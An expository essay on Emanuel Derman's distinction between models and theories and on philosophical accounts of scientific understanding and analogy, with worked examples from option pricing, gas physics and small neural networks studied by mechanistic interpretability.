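# Models, theories and what counts as understanding a neural network

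## What does it mean to say that models give relative understanding and theories absolute understanding?

Emanuel Derman, a particle physicist who later spent 17 years at Goldman Sachs, distinguishes models from theories, though the two words are nearly interchangeable in ordinary speech. A model, in his sense, conveys what a thing is like by comparing it with something people already understand, so the understanding it gives is relative to that other thing. A theory gives absolute understanding because it states what the thing is, without relying on a comparison.

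Derman's sentence "light is Maxwell's equations" refers to the equations with which James Clerk Maxwell described electricity and magnetism in the nineteenth century. It claims that light and the equations are the same thing, which leaves nothing further to compare. The sentence "the network plans its rhyme" describes an artificial neural network that writes verse, using a word taken from human life. It could mean only that the verse comes out as a planner's would. It could also mean that the network computes the rhyming word before it writes the line and that the line depends on that word, or that what happens inside the network resembles what a poet does. Evidence for a weaker one of these claims may not support a stronger one.

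### Three marks of a model

Derman (2011) set out the distinction between models and theories in the finance journal article *Metaphors, Models & Theories*. He expanded it in *Metaphors, Models and Theories*, a chapter of his book *Models.Behaving.Badly*. Both texts distinguish models from theories by the same three features.

A model describes something by comparing it to something else, while a theory describes the thing itself. People once called the computer an electronic brain and now call the brain a computer. Derman counts both descriptions as models because each applies the properties of one thing to another. He uses grammar to tell models from theories. One can say that stock prices behave like smoke spreading through a room, but not that light behaves like Maxwell's equations, because the equations describe light itself.

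A model also remains different from its object. When Derman was eight, he built a balsa-wood aeroplane powered by a rubber band. It had an aeroplane's frame and flew for perhaps ten seconds, but it had no seats or working doors. A four-year-old would have accepted fewer likenesses and an aircraft designer would have wanted many more, so which ones matter depends on the user. Derman says that a successful theory, by contrast, becomes almost indistinguishable from its object.

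Finally, a model needs justification, while a theory needs only verification. ("Justification" is the book's term; the 2011 paper uses "explanation".) A listener can fairly ask why the comparison in a model should hold, but mainly wants to know whether a theory is right. Derman's example is the contraction of fast-moving rods. Hendrik Lorentz derived it from elaborate models of the atoms in a rod and the forces between them, and those models needed a defence. Albert Einstein reached much the same result by asking what it means to speak of the length of a rod.

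Derman holds that a theory can be wrong, so "absolute" must describe the form of an account rather than its truth, even though some of his phrases suggest otherwise ("theories, in contrast, are the real thing"). Newton's laws are not quite accurate, but he still counts them as a theory rather than a model because the intent behind them was to find the principles by which bodies move. Intent is hard to apply as a criterion, though, since it belongs to the theorist and no experiment on the object can reveal it. A more usable test is whether one can delete the comparison and keep the content.

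One of Derman's favourite cases passes that test. In 1928 Paul Dirac found an equation for the electron that had two unwanted solutions with negative energy. To make sense of them, he pictured empty space as a sea of negative-energy electrons. Light could knock an electron out of the sea, leaving a hole that would act like an electron with positive charge. Carl Anderson discovered such a particle, the positron, in 1932. Physicists later rebuilt the account as a theory of quantum fields, which gives the same results without the sea. In contrast, Aage Bohr, Ben Mottelson and James Rainwater explained the excited states of uranium with the help of a model that treats the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. Without the drop, little of that explanation remains. Derman calls Dirac's equation a theory and the drop a model, although both belong to physics and both worked.

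### What Derman puts on each side

Derman considers the Standard Model of particle physics a theory, despite its name. It describes quarks, leptons and the forces between them without likening quarks to anything else, and it combines Maxwell's electromagnetism, Dirac's electron and Enrico Fermi's account of radioactive decay in one framework. The theory had to be checked against experiment. It implied a small left-right asymmetry in how electrons bounce off protons, and Derman calculated the size of that asymmetry in his 1973 doctoral thesis. In 1978 experimenters at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center found an asymmetry of the right size.

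The Black-Scholes model, which Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973, gives relative understanding. It prices a stock option, a contract that pays its holder if a share rises and loses no more than its purchase price if the share falls. It does this by finding a mixture of shares and borrowed money with the same payoffs as the option, and setting the option's price to what the mixture costs. In a simplified version with a single step, suppose a share costs $100 today and must end at either $120 or $90, and that loans carry no interest. An option to buy the share at $100 will then pay $20 or nothing. A trader who borrows $60 and buys two-thirds of a share for $66.67 puts in $6.67 of her own. If the share ends at $120, her holding is worth $80 and she keeps $20 after repaying the loan. If it ends at $90, her holding is worth $60 and she keeps nothing. Her payoffs match the option's,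 so the option should also cost $6.67.

The full model repeats this trade at every instant, assuming that the price moves smoothly and at random with a fixed degree of fluctuation. The result depends on such assumptions, because the mixture matches the option only under the listed circumstances. If the share in the example drops to $70, the trader's holding is worth $46.67 but she owes $60, so she is $13.33 short, while someone who bought the option has lost only its price. Derman compares the model to a soufflé recipe, which makes assumptions about egg whites, but he thinks people know far more about egg whites than about markets.

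Derman's most surprising example of a theory is the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza's account of the emotions, which uses no mathematics and builds them from pain, pleasure and desire. Love is pleasure associated with an external object, envy is pain at another's pleasure, and cruelty is the desire to hurt someone whom one loves or pities. Derman calls this a theory because Spinoza does not explain people by likening them to some other system. Derman himself likens envy to a convertible bond, but Spinoza's definition does not depend on that comparison. In *Emanuel Derman’s Models.Behaving.Badly* (2011), a review of the book on mathbabe, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil notes that the account counts as a theory even though it may not be true, since someone could construct a rival one just as well.

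A description without comparisons still needs basic terms that its readers can grasp directly. Spinoza's definitions end with pleasure, pain and desire, which every reader knows at first hand. Derman holds the same about language, which he pictures as a tower of metaphors resting on a few words, such as "push" and "down", that people understand through their bodies.

### An apartment priced by comparison

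Derman's simplest model prices a seven-room apartment on Park Avenue, in New York, from the known price of a two-room apartment in Battery Park City, at the southern end of Manhattan. He gives no figures, but any will do. Say that the small apartment has 800 square feet and sold for $1,000,000. The implied price is

$1,000,000 ÷ 800 = $1,250 per square foot.

If the Park Avenue apartment has 3,000 square feet, the model puts it at

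3,000 × $1,250 = $3,750,000.

A careful buyer then adjusts the estimate by rule of thumb for the view, the light and the location. Adding ten per cent for a better view, for example, would bring it to $4,125,000.

The model takes its figure of $1,250 per square foot from one apartment in another district. Derman points out that this figure differs from the cost of building a square foot, because it also reflects that apartment's neighbourhood, quality of construction and exposure. Multiplying it by 3,000 assumes that these factors add the same value per square foot uptown. If buyers on Park Avenue in fact pay $2,000 per square foot, the apartment is worth $6,000,000 and the uncorrected estimate is $2,250,000 too low. The estimate can also be wrong because price may not grow in proportion to area. Seven rooms together may be scarce enough to fetch more per square foot than two.

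More evidence of the same kind would not expose either error. Suppose a second apartment in Battery Park City, of 1,000 square feet, sells for exactly $1,250,000. The model fits this sale perfectly, but only a sale on Park Avenue could test whether Park Avenue is like Battery Park City. Derman calls setting a model's numbers from known cases "calibration", and he calls it dangerous for this reason. He does not conclude that people should stop calibrating models. Price per square foot puts many different apartments on one scale, and a rough ranking is often what a buyer wants. He thinks no better method is available in finance, because the value of a security always comes from the price of a similar one.

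### Other things that people call models

Derman's claim applies to only some uses of the word "model". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists dozens of kinds of model, and five senses of the word matter for what follows.

The sense that fits him best is analogy. Physicists have treated a gas as a crowd of billiard balls. The philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the properties into those that balls and molecules share (mass), those that they do not (colour), and those not yet known to belong to either group. Researchers can look to the last group for new questions to investigate. Some analogies rest on form alone. A swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit obey the same equation, though they have no material in common.

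An idealisation is a deliberate simplification or distortion, such as a frictionless plane or a planet with all its mass at one point. Derman's account of models includes idealisations, since he says that models always simplify and "sweep dirt under the rug". It is less clear that idealisations compare one thing to another. A physicist who ignores the slight friction of an ice rink has not obviously likened the rink to anything familiar.

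Economists and engineers also call a set of equations a model. Derman does so only in some cases. He counts Dirac's equation as a theory and the equations of a weather forecast as a model. The weather equations fit his distinction awkwardly, because they come from physics and chemistry and describe air and water directly. He calls them a model because they include only a few of an endless number of quantities. They therefore have one of his marks of a model, a gap between the description and the thing described, but they make no evident comparison with something else, which is another of his marks.

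In logic, a model is any structure that makes the axioms of a theory true. For example, the three corners and three sides of a triangle satisfy the axiom that any two points lie on exactly one line, so the triangle is a model of that axiom. Derman's claim does not apply to models in this sense, because they aren't used to explain a strange thing by a familiar one.

The remaining sense of "model" causes the most trouble. Computer scientists call a trained neural network a model. Neupert, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences*, warn students that a scientific model is a simplified representation of some phenomenon, while a machine learning model is usually a complicated adjustable function that approximates a statistical pattern. In an example from *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), a researcher predicts pupils'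 mathematics grades. Her linear formula, with one variable, has a mean squared error of 16.0. A small neural network that uses every available variable reduces the error to 8.9, but it is very unclear what its internal numbers correspond to in the pupils or their schooling.

Networks that produce language raise the same doubt on a larger scale. The blog New Savanna (2026) contrasts them with economists' causal models because they turn input into output and reveal almost nothing about how language works. 4 gravitons' *Generalizing a Black Box Theory* (2024), a physics blog post, adds that such a network trains on text produced by many human brains in many circumstances, and that nobody thinks the network is a true account of those brains in the way physicists think atomic theory is true. Both sources judge the network as a representation of something else. Researchers can also treat the network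 as the object to be represented, in which case their descriptions of its insides are the models or theories.

Derman wrote about physics and finance, and briefly about Spinoza. He did not discuss neural networks, so applying his distinction to them goes beyond what he claimed.

### Networks and the study of their insides

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made up of many small ones, called units. Each unit takes some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from earlier ones. The weights are the same for every input, so only the activations change from one input to the next. According to *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025), early layers in image-processing networks detect edges and textures, and deeper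 layers recognise objects and scenes.

A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each either 0 or 1. Its task is to output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and otherwise 0. Two units in the middle suffice:

- h₁ = max(0, a + b)
- h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)
- output = h₁ − 2h₂

| a, b | h₁ | h₂ | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

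Training can find the weight of −2, so nobody has to choose it by hand. A program compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the weight that should be −2 starts at −1 and the others are already in place. For the input 1, 1 the output is 2 − 1 = 1, but it should be 0, so the squared error is 1. The slope of the squared error with respect to the weight is 2. If each step lowers the weight by a quarter of the slope, the first step moves it to −1.5 and the output to 0.5. The second step moves the weight to −1.75, and further steps bring it closer to −2. Large networks learn in broadly this way with billions of weights, and their makers never write down the procedure that the trained network carries out.

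That is a problem for anyone who wants to know how a network does its task, because the same behaviour can come from different insides. Here is another network:

- k₁ = max(0, a − b)
- k₂ = max(0, b − a)
- output = k₁ + k₂

The network with k₁ and k₂ gives the same output as the one with h₁ and h₂ for all four inputs. "Add up the ones, then subtract two if both are on" correctly describes how the network with h₁ and h₂ works, but not the network with k₁ and k₂, which never adds the inputs together. We therefore can't tell from inputs and outputs alone whether the description is true of a given network.

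We can tell the two networks apart by intervening, which means changing a number inside a network and watching the output. We can run each network on the input 1, 1, but give its second middle unit the activation it has for the input 1, 0. In the network that adds, h₂ drops from 1 to 0 and the output rises from 0 to 2. In the other network, k₂ is 0 for both inputs, so the output doesn't change.

This kind of work is called mechanistic interpretability. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an AI Frontiers article by critics, describes the field's aim as finding the neurons (another word for units) and circuits responsible for a given task. A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out one computation; in the examples above, the whole network is the circuit. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi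 define the field more strictly. They require explanations to be about the network itself, to identify causes and mechanisms inside it, and to be claims that evidence could show to be false.

A single unit in a large network rarely matches one recognisable property. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation across many units, usually directions in activation space. Each feature stands for one property of the input or output, such as the presence of a place name. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, by Goodfire, a company that sells such tools, describes features as representations of concepts.

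It is harder to show that a pattern represents something than to show that a researcher can read something from it. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an experiment on a network of 599,296 parameters that adds three-digit numbers. Simple classifiers could read the digits of the answer from the activations without error. The experimenter then transplanted activations from one sum into another and repeated the test on fresh examples. Some of the proposed mechanisms held up and others failed, including some that had seemed to match the arithmetic very well. The post distinguishes between saying that a network behaved as though something mattered to it and saying that it represented the thing internally. The same distinction applies to the sentence about the rhyme.

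Much of this vocabulary consists of comparisons. "Neuron" comes from biology and "circuit" from electronics. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes the field's goal as an analogue of a precise MRI scan. By contrast, the formula h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1) describes everything the unit computes without comparing it to anything. A list of all the weights and connections in a large network is also complete and free of comparisons, and Goodfire stresses that researchers have full access to it. Yet Amodei says that his own industry does not understand the systems it builds, which he calls nearly unprecedented in the history of technology. If he is right, people can have an exact description of a network that makes no comparisons and still not understand the network.

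## What does understanding something require beyond knowing it or predicting it?

If knowing all of a network's weights is not enough to understand it, understanding must require more than knowing true statements. Philosophers neglected the question of what understanding requires for much of the twentieth century. Those who studied knowledge mostly wrote about knowing single facts, and Carl Hempel, whose work shaped the philosophy of explanation, distrusted talk of understanding because he thought it was a feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), philosophers returned to the topic only at the end of the century.

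### Knowing, predicting and two kinds of understanding

People can acquire knowledge easily and one fact at a time. A person who looks out of the window knows that it is raining, but may have no idea why or when it will stop. Even knowing the cause may not be enough for understanding. Duncan Pritchard imagines someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. She will probably keep asking questions until she sees how the moon's pull could do that. Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, describes a student who knows Newton's laws and knows on good authority that Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from them. The student knows every statement in the explanation, but Strevens says he does not understand why Kepler's laws hold if he cannot see how the derivation works.

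Prediction can also come without understanding. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, describes 32 neural networks that together forecast four weather variables across the globe almost as well as a leading European weather model. Their makers put almost no knowledge of the weather into them. A forecaster who reads their output learns what the weather will do but not why. The philosophers of physics Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks make the same point with an imaginary oracle that predicts every observation perfectly. They would not call it a scientific theory, because nobody could see how it arrived at its predictions. Good predictions are still evidence of understanding. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* treats their range and precision as one rough measure of understanding, and adds that science requires people to be able to explain what they understand to others.

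Understanding why one event happened differs from understanding a subject. Someone may understand why a storm broke over Bern on Tuesday but have little grasp of the climate. In *An Anatomy of Understanding*, Elgin (2023) calls the grasp of a whole topic "objectual understanding", as opposed to understanding that can be stated in a sentence.

*Understanding Physics* (2021) argues that philosophers of explanation have mostly focused on "why" questions and overlooked questions about what a thing is, such as "What is gravity?" and "What is light?" Derman's theories answer these "what" questions, so most accounts of understanding address only part of what he means by absolute understanding.

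### A heated gas, by formula and by molecules

Suppose a rigid, sealed vessel holds gas at 300 K and a pressure of 100 kilopascals, about that of the air outside. (The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so 300 K is roughly 27 °C.) A heater warms the gas to 330 K. At a fixed volume, pressure is proportional to temperature in kelvin, so the new pressure is

100 × 330 ÷ 300 = 110 kilopascals.

A person can do this calculation with no idea of what a gas is. She can also get it badly wrong without noticing. If she uses the Celsius temperatures, 27 and 57, she will predict that the pressure more than doubles. WebAssign's *Kinetic Theory* warns students about this mistake with the example of a gas that warms from 10 °C to 30 °C. Its pressure rises by a factor of 1.07, but dividing the Celsius temperatures gives a factor of 3.

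The other route goes through the molecules. Let the vessel be a cube with sides of length *L*, and let one molecule of mass *m* fly back and forth between two opposite walls at speed *v*. Each time it bounces off a wall, its momentum changes by 2*mv*. It travels 2*L* before it hits the same wall again, so it hits that wall *v*/2*L* times a second. Its average push on the wall is

2*mv* × *v*/2*L* = *mv*²/*L*.

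Eastern Illinois University's *Kinetic Theory of Gases* simplifies the rest by assuming that a third of the *N* molecules move along each of the three directions, all at the same speed. The total force on a wall is then *Nmv*²/3*L*. Dividing by the wall's area, *L*², gives the pressure:

*P* = *Nmv*²/3*L*³.

The temperature of such a gas is proportional to the kinetic energy of its molecules, ½*mv*². A temperature rise of 10 per cent therefore raises *v*² by 10 per cent and *v* by about 4.9 per cent. Each molecule hits the walls 4.9 per cent more often and 4.9 per cent harder, so the pressure rises by a factor of 1.049 × 1.049, or about 1.10, again giving 110 kilopascals. Someone who has followed this once can reason without the algebra that hotter molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure must rise.

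### Which of these is understanding?

De Regt and Dieks would credit the person who reasons about molecules with understanding. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, they hold that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. To understand a phenomenon, scientists need an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with observation and does not contradict itself. Whether a theory is intelligible depends on the skills of the people using it. An experienced chemist who can see at a glance from the formula that pressure and temperature rise together finds the formula intelligible too, but a student who can only put in numbers does not.

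For Strevens, a person understands why something happens if and only if she grasps a correct explanation of it. Grasping an explanation takes more than knowing it, as his example of the student with Kepler's laws shows, but it does not require inventiveness. A reader who could never have worked out the molecular argument alone still understands why the pressure rises if she sees how the rise follows from that argument. Whether the formula provides understanding depends on what counts as an explanation, and Strevens does not tie his criterion to one answer. Hempel thought an explanation deduces the event from a law, and the formula allows that deduction. Strevens himself thinks an explanation has to identify the causes that made the difference, which probably requires describing the molecules.

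Kareem Khalifa's requirements are less psychological. He treats understanding as knowledge of explanations, and thinks it improves as a person knows more of the correct explanations, knows how they connect, and has tested them against rivals as scientists do. Understanding also takes abilities, but he calls them "especially unspecial". On this view, knowing the formula may give a little understanding and knowing about the molecules more, and a physicist who can derive the formula from the behaviour of the molecules has more still. Strevens's example of the student is an objection to Khalifa, but how serious it is depends on whether someone who takes a derivation on trust knows the explanation.

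James Woodward, who studies causal explanation, offers a more practical test of understanding, which is whether a person can say what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who has only heard the answer "110" cannot. Someone with the formula can calculate that the pressure would have been 120 kilopascals at 360 K, or 55 at 330 K in a vessel twice the size. But the formula contains no mass, and its user cannot tell whether mass makes no difference or whether somebody left it out. The person with the molecular picture can work out that molecules four times as heavy at the same temperature would move half as fast, so each would hit the wall half as often but with twice the momentum, and the pressure would stay the same. She can also see that if the molecules attracted one another strongly, those about to hit the wall would be pulled back and the pressure would be lower than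 the formula predicts.

Alison Hills bases a definition of understanding on this kind of competence. Beisbart lists the six abilities she requires, along with a true belief about what explains what. A person must be able to follow someone else's explanation, give it in her own words, infer the fact from its explanation, and infer the explanation from the fact. She must also be able to make both inferences for a similar case. With the gas, she must infer higher pressure from faster molecules, and lower pressure from slower molecules when the vessel cools. She must also find the right reason when told that the air in a hot-air balloon expands, which the University of Calgary's *Pressure and Temperature* explains by the same collisions. The user of the formula can make some of these inferences, but she can say little when asked why.

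Stephen Grimm thinks such abilities matter because what people grasp is a structure whose parts depend on one another, and they grasp it only if they can anticipate how a change in one part will affect the rest. The formula relates temperature and volume to pressure, and the molecular account adds the speed of the molecules and the frequency and force of their impacts as intermediate steps. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge, with grasping as its characteristic mental act. Emily Sullivan doubts that these abilities distinguish understanding from knowledge at all. She points out that to know a traffic light is red, a driver must also be able to notice if it were green.

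Elgin would ask whether the person understands gases in general, which can't be judged from a single vessel. She would require a connected body of information that also covers the balloon, why a gas cools when it pushes a piston outwards, and when the formula fails. Neither the formula nor the molecular argument is enough by itself, though the molecular argument is easier to build on.

### The feeling of understanding

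Anyone in these examples might feel sure that she understands, including the student who used Celsius. The philosopher Carl Craver, quoted in Thompson's *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, writes that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) observes that scientists and laypeople alike take the feeling of understanding as a sign that an explanation is correct. He thinks the feeling misleads them, because it has also accompanied explanations that explain very little by current standards.

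De Regt read Trout as dismissing understanding itself, but Trout rejected that reading in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* (2022). Despite this dispute, both hold that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* groups them together because both identify understanding by what people can do.

Psychologists have measured how much people overestimate their own understanding. In experiments published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked 16 graduate students at Yale to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well they understood a long list of things, mostly devices. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, from a set that included a zip, a flush toilet, a cylinder lock and a helicopter. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings fell.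 Rozenblit and Keil called this effect the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for the plots of films. People seem to judge what they know more accurately than what they can explain.

These ratings are self-reports, and a lower rating could partly reflect embarrassment at having written a poor paragraph. But Keil also found that people's explanations of how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle were often very wrong. The task that exposed the illusion is close to one of Hills's six abilities, giving the explanation in one's own words.

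### Must the explanation be true?

All these philosophers expect a person who understands a fact to see how it follows from its explanation, and most also expect her to apply the explanation to new cases. But a person can do all of this with a false explanation. In the eighteenth century, many chemists thought that heat was a weightless fluid, caloric, whose particles repelled one another. On that theory, one can see without calculation that heating the vessel raises the pressure, because it adds caloric and the crowded particles push harder against the walls. A believer in caloric could put this explanation in her own words and say what would happen if the vessel cooled or were larger.

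Strevens would say that the believer in caloric understands the caloric theory, because she can use it to explain things, but doesn't understand why the pressure rises, because the fluid in her explanation doesn't exist. He says the same of the chemists who explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and of creationists who believe that a flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. Hills also requires a true explanation, and Khalifa a correct one. De Regt (2015) disagrees, arguing in *Scientific understanding* that the crucial condition is that a theory be intelligible, not that it be true. He does require theories to agree with observation, but he treats this as a value that scientists may weigh differently from case to case. An objection in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is that stories made up to fit the facts could then meet his conditions. *Explicating objectual understanding*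 treats truth as a matter of degree, at least for understanding whole subjects. On this account, people understand a subject better when they can use their theory of it better, when the theory fits the facts better, and when they have better reasons for holding it. The believer in caloric would do well on use but badly on fit with the facts.

The molecular argument is also a problem for a strict demand for truth, because real molecules do not all move at one speed along three directions. Elgin concludes that scientific understanding cannot consist only of true beliefs. Strevens replies that such assumptions, properly read, make true claims about what does not matter. When physicists leave out the attraction between distant molecules, for example, they are claiming that it makes no difference to the approximate gas law. This reply may not work for all false models, but it lets him treat caloric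 and the simplified molecules differently. Heating more sealed vessels would not have distinguished the two, since pressure should rise on either account. Better evidence came in 1798, when Count Rumford observed that boring a cannon went on producing heat for as long as the horses kept turning the machinery, which is hard to explain if heat is a fluid stored in the metal.

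## Do we understand a strange thing by comparing it with a familiar one?

The caloric theory explains the pressure of a gas by comparing it to a crowd pushing outwards, and the molecular theory compares it to small balls hitting a wall. Many physicists and philosophers have thought that explanations work because they make this kind of comparison with ordinary life. According to this familiarity view, people understand a strange thing when they can trace it back to things they are used to.

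### The case for familiarity

The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1927 that an explanation reduces a situation to elements so familiar that "our curiosity rests". The philosopher William Dray held the same view about gases. He argued that molecules would not explain why a gas presses on its container if a jostling crowd did not explain why the walls of a packed tent bulge. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, quotes both men to disagree with them.

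In lectures at Baltimore in 1884, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, said that he could not understand a thing until he could make a mechanical model of it, and that this was why he did not understand the electromagnetic theory of light. The French physicist Pierre Duhem found this taste for familiar mechanisms comic. He complained that an English account of electricity was so full of strings, pulleys, pearl beads and toothed wheels that it read like a tour of a factory.

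Norman Campbell, another physicist, had an argument for the view that does not depend on taste. He held that a theory is valuable only if it displays an analogy with known laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), he thought that only the analogy sets a theory apart from the many others that would yield the same laws. To show this, he made up a theory without one. It concerns the law that the electrical resistance *R* of a pure metal is proportional to its absolute temperature *T*. The theory has four hidden quantities. Two of them, *a* and *b*, never change, while *c* and *d* vary but always equal each other. Campbell then stipulates that

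*R* = *a*(*c*² + *d*²) and *T* = *cd*/*b*.

Since *c* = *d*, it follows that *R* = 2*ac*² and *T* = *c*²/*b*, so

*R* ÷ *T* = 2*ab*,

which is constant, as the law requires. The derivation is valid, but nobody would say that it explains why hot metals resist more. Campbell blamed the lack of any likeness between the hidden quantities and things we know.

However, Campbell's example has another fault, which is that the theory yields only the one law he built it to yield. The molecular theory of gases, by contrast, also has consequences for heavier molecules, bigger vessels and gases that push pistons. A theory that resembled nothing familiar but had as many consequences might explain very well.

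### Familiar things that need explaining

Science often explains familiar things by strange ones. Everyone has seen light bounce off a mirror and bend in water, and physicists explain both by electromagnetic waves, which few people find familiar. Friedman points out that if explaining something meant relating it to something familiar, most of contemporary physics could not explain anything. He adds that people can be thoroughly familiar with refrigerators and televisions and have no idea why they work.

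The dark night sky is an even plainer case. Edmund Halley realised in 1720 that it should be bright if Newton's picture of the universe was right. If stars fill an endless, unchanging space, every line of sight eventually ends on a star. The usual explanation today is that the universe has a finite age, so light from the most distant regions has not had time to reach us. This explains a familiar fact, that the sky is dark at night, by something much less familiar, an expanding universe with a beginning.

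Hempel objected that familiarity also varies from person to person. Engineers are familiar with springs and mathematicians with integrals, so the same account would explain a phenomenon to one and not to the other. Hempel left talk of understanding to psychology because he wanted a notion of explanation that does not depend on who is listening. Friedman accepts that aim but thinks Hempel gave up too much. Understanding is psychological, he argues, but it need not vary from person to person. Rational belief is psychological too, yet what is rational to believe on given evidence is the same for everybody. Friedman proposes that a theory gives understanding when it reduces the number of separate facts that people have to accept without explanation.

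Michael Scriven tried to repair the view by requiring an explanation to relate the strange thing to something the listener already *understands*, which excludes the refrigerator. This is very close to what Derman says about models. But Friedman replies that explanations in physics often end with the behaviour of fundamental particles, which nobody can explain further, and that they are no worse as explanations. Shaffer (2020) sets out an opposing argument, that something can explain only if it has itself been explained. This requirement leads either to an endless chain of explanations or to an unexplained starting point, which breaks the rule. Derman avoids the problem because he applies the requirement only to models and lets the chain end with a theory.

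De Regt replies to Hempel differently, agreeing that familiarity varies but not counting this against familiarity, since he already ties intelligibility to the skills of a theory's users. Kelvin had spent his life among machines and could see at once what a system of springs and wheels would do, so mechanical models were good tools for him. A physicist with different training can work just as easily with a theory that resembles nothing in daily life. Familiar tools can therefore help people understand, but understanding doesn't consist of familiarity or require it.

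Familiarity may also come after a theory succeeds. The philosopher N. R. Hanson described successful theories as passing through three stages. Scientists first treat a new theory as a "black box" that only gives the right numbers. It becomes a "grey box" as its predictions prove better than those of its rivals, and finally a "glass box" that scientists use as their standard of what makes sense. If Hanson is right, a feeling of familiarity may show only that a theory has been around for a while.

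### How an analogy carries knowledge over

Even if explanation doesn't require a familiar comparison, a comparison can still teach people something. Water flowing through a narrow pipe obeys a simple law, as long as the flow is smooth:

pressure difference = flow × a constant for that pipe.

Electric current in a wire obeys Ohm's law:

voltage = current × the resistance of that wire.

Suppose someone knows a lot about pipes but knows only Ohm's law about wires. She knows that two equal pipes side by side carry twice as much water as one at the same pressure. She infers that two equal wires side by side will carry twice as much current as one at the same voltage, and an ammeter confirms it. She also knows that a cut pipe spills its water, but if she infers that a cut wire spills electricity, she is wrong, because the current stops.

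Hesse took names for her three groups of properties from the economist John Maynard Keynes: the positive analogy (shared), the negative analogy (not shared) and the neutral analogy (not yet known). For the person with the pipes, the two laws were the positive analogy, and the pair of wires and the cut wire belonged to the neutral analogy until she tried them. She learned something new only from the neutral analogy, and she could not know beforehand which of its properties would turn out to be shared.

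Hesse thought an analogy needed more than a long list of likenesses. She also asked whether the relations *within* the source, usually causal ones, could hold in the target. The psychologist Dedre Gentner centres her account, structure mapping, on relations. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) describes how people line up two systems by matching their relations, and pair objects that play the same role. Pressure corresponds to voltage because each drives a flow, though the two have nothing visible in common. People prefer to match whole systems of connected relations rather than single facts, a preference Gentner calls systematicity. If the source contains a further relation connected to the matched system, they consider whether it also holds in the target, then check it against what they know of the target. They don't carry over the wetness of water, because it plays no part in how pressure drives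 the flow.

Systematicity is a better account of how people make analogies than of which analogies are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an argument for life on Mars based on the microbes that live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Present-day Mars is very cold, so it matches those lakes more fully than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But the microbes live there despite the cold, and cold counts against life on Mars too, so the argument is stronger for early Mars even though the match is less complete.

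People also tend to choose sources for their surface resemblance when they should look for shared relations. In an experiment that Gentner describes, participants had to argue by analogy for a course of action in a given scenario. The researchers had written the scenarios to parallel the plots of popular films the participants had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario also looked like the film on the surface, 70 per cent of participants used the film, compared with 30 per cent when only the underlying relations matched.

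### Light, sound and the ether

In the nineteenth century, physicists compared light with sound and with waves on water, and much of what they carried over was right.

| Sound in air | Light | Status by the 1820s |
|---|---|---|
| Echoes return from a wall | A mirror reflects | Positive |
| Pitch depends on frequency | Colour depends on frequency | Positive |
| Two sounds can cancel out | Two beams can cancel out | Positive |
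| Air vibrates along the line of travel | Light vibrates across it | Negative |
| A medium, the air, carries the wave | Does a medium carry it? | Neutral |

The positive analogy between sound and light includes laws as well as a list of shared properties, and these laws explain even a difference between the two. For every wave, speed equals frequency times wavelength. Sound travels at about 343 metres a second, so a note of 440 vibrations a second has a wavelength of 343 ÷ 440, or 0.78 metres. Green light travels at 300 million metres a second and vibrates about 550 million million times a second, so its wavelength is roughly 0.00055 millimetres. Waves spread out noticeably after passing through an opening about as wide as their wavelength. A doorway is about that wide for sound but more than a million times too wide for light, so a person in the corridor can hear a conversation in the next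 room without seeing the speakers.

The medium was part of the neutral analogy. Sound is a motion of air and a water wave is a motion of water, so it seemed that light must be a motion of something too, which physicists called the ether. A bell in a jar falls silent when a pump removes the air, but it stays visible, so the ether had to fill even a vacuum. It also had to be stiff, because light vibrates across its line of travel, and air and other fluids cannot carry such vibrations through their interior. And it had to let the planets through without slowing them.

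Maxwell gave one of the best arguments for a medium that carries light. Sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth, and during that time its energy must be somewhere in between. In *A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field* (1865), Maxwell concluded that a medium holds this energy, half as motion and half as elastic strain, as in a vibrating spring. Physicists still accept that the energy is in the space between the Sun and the Earth, but the idea that only a moving and straining substance could hold it came from the comparison with springs and sound waves.

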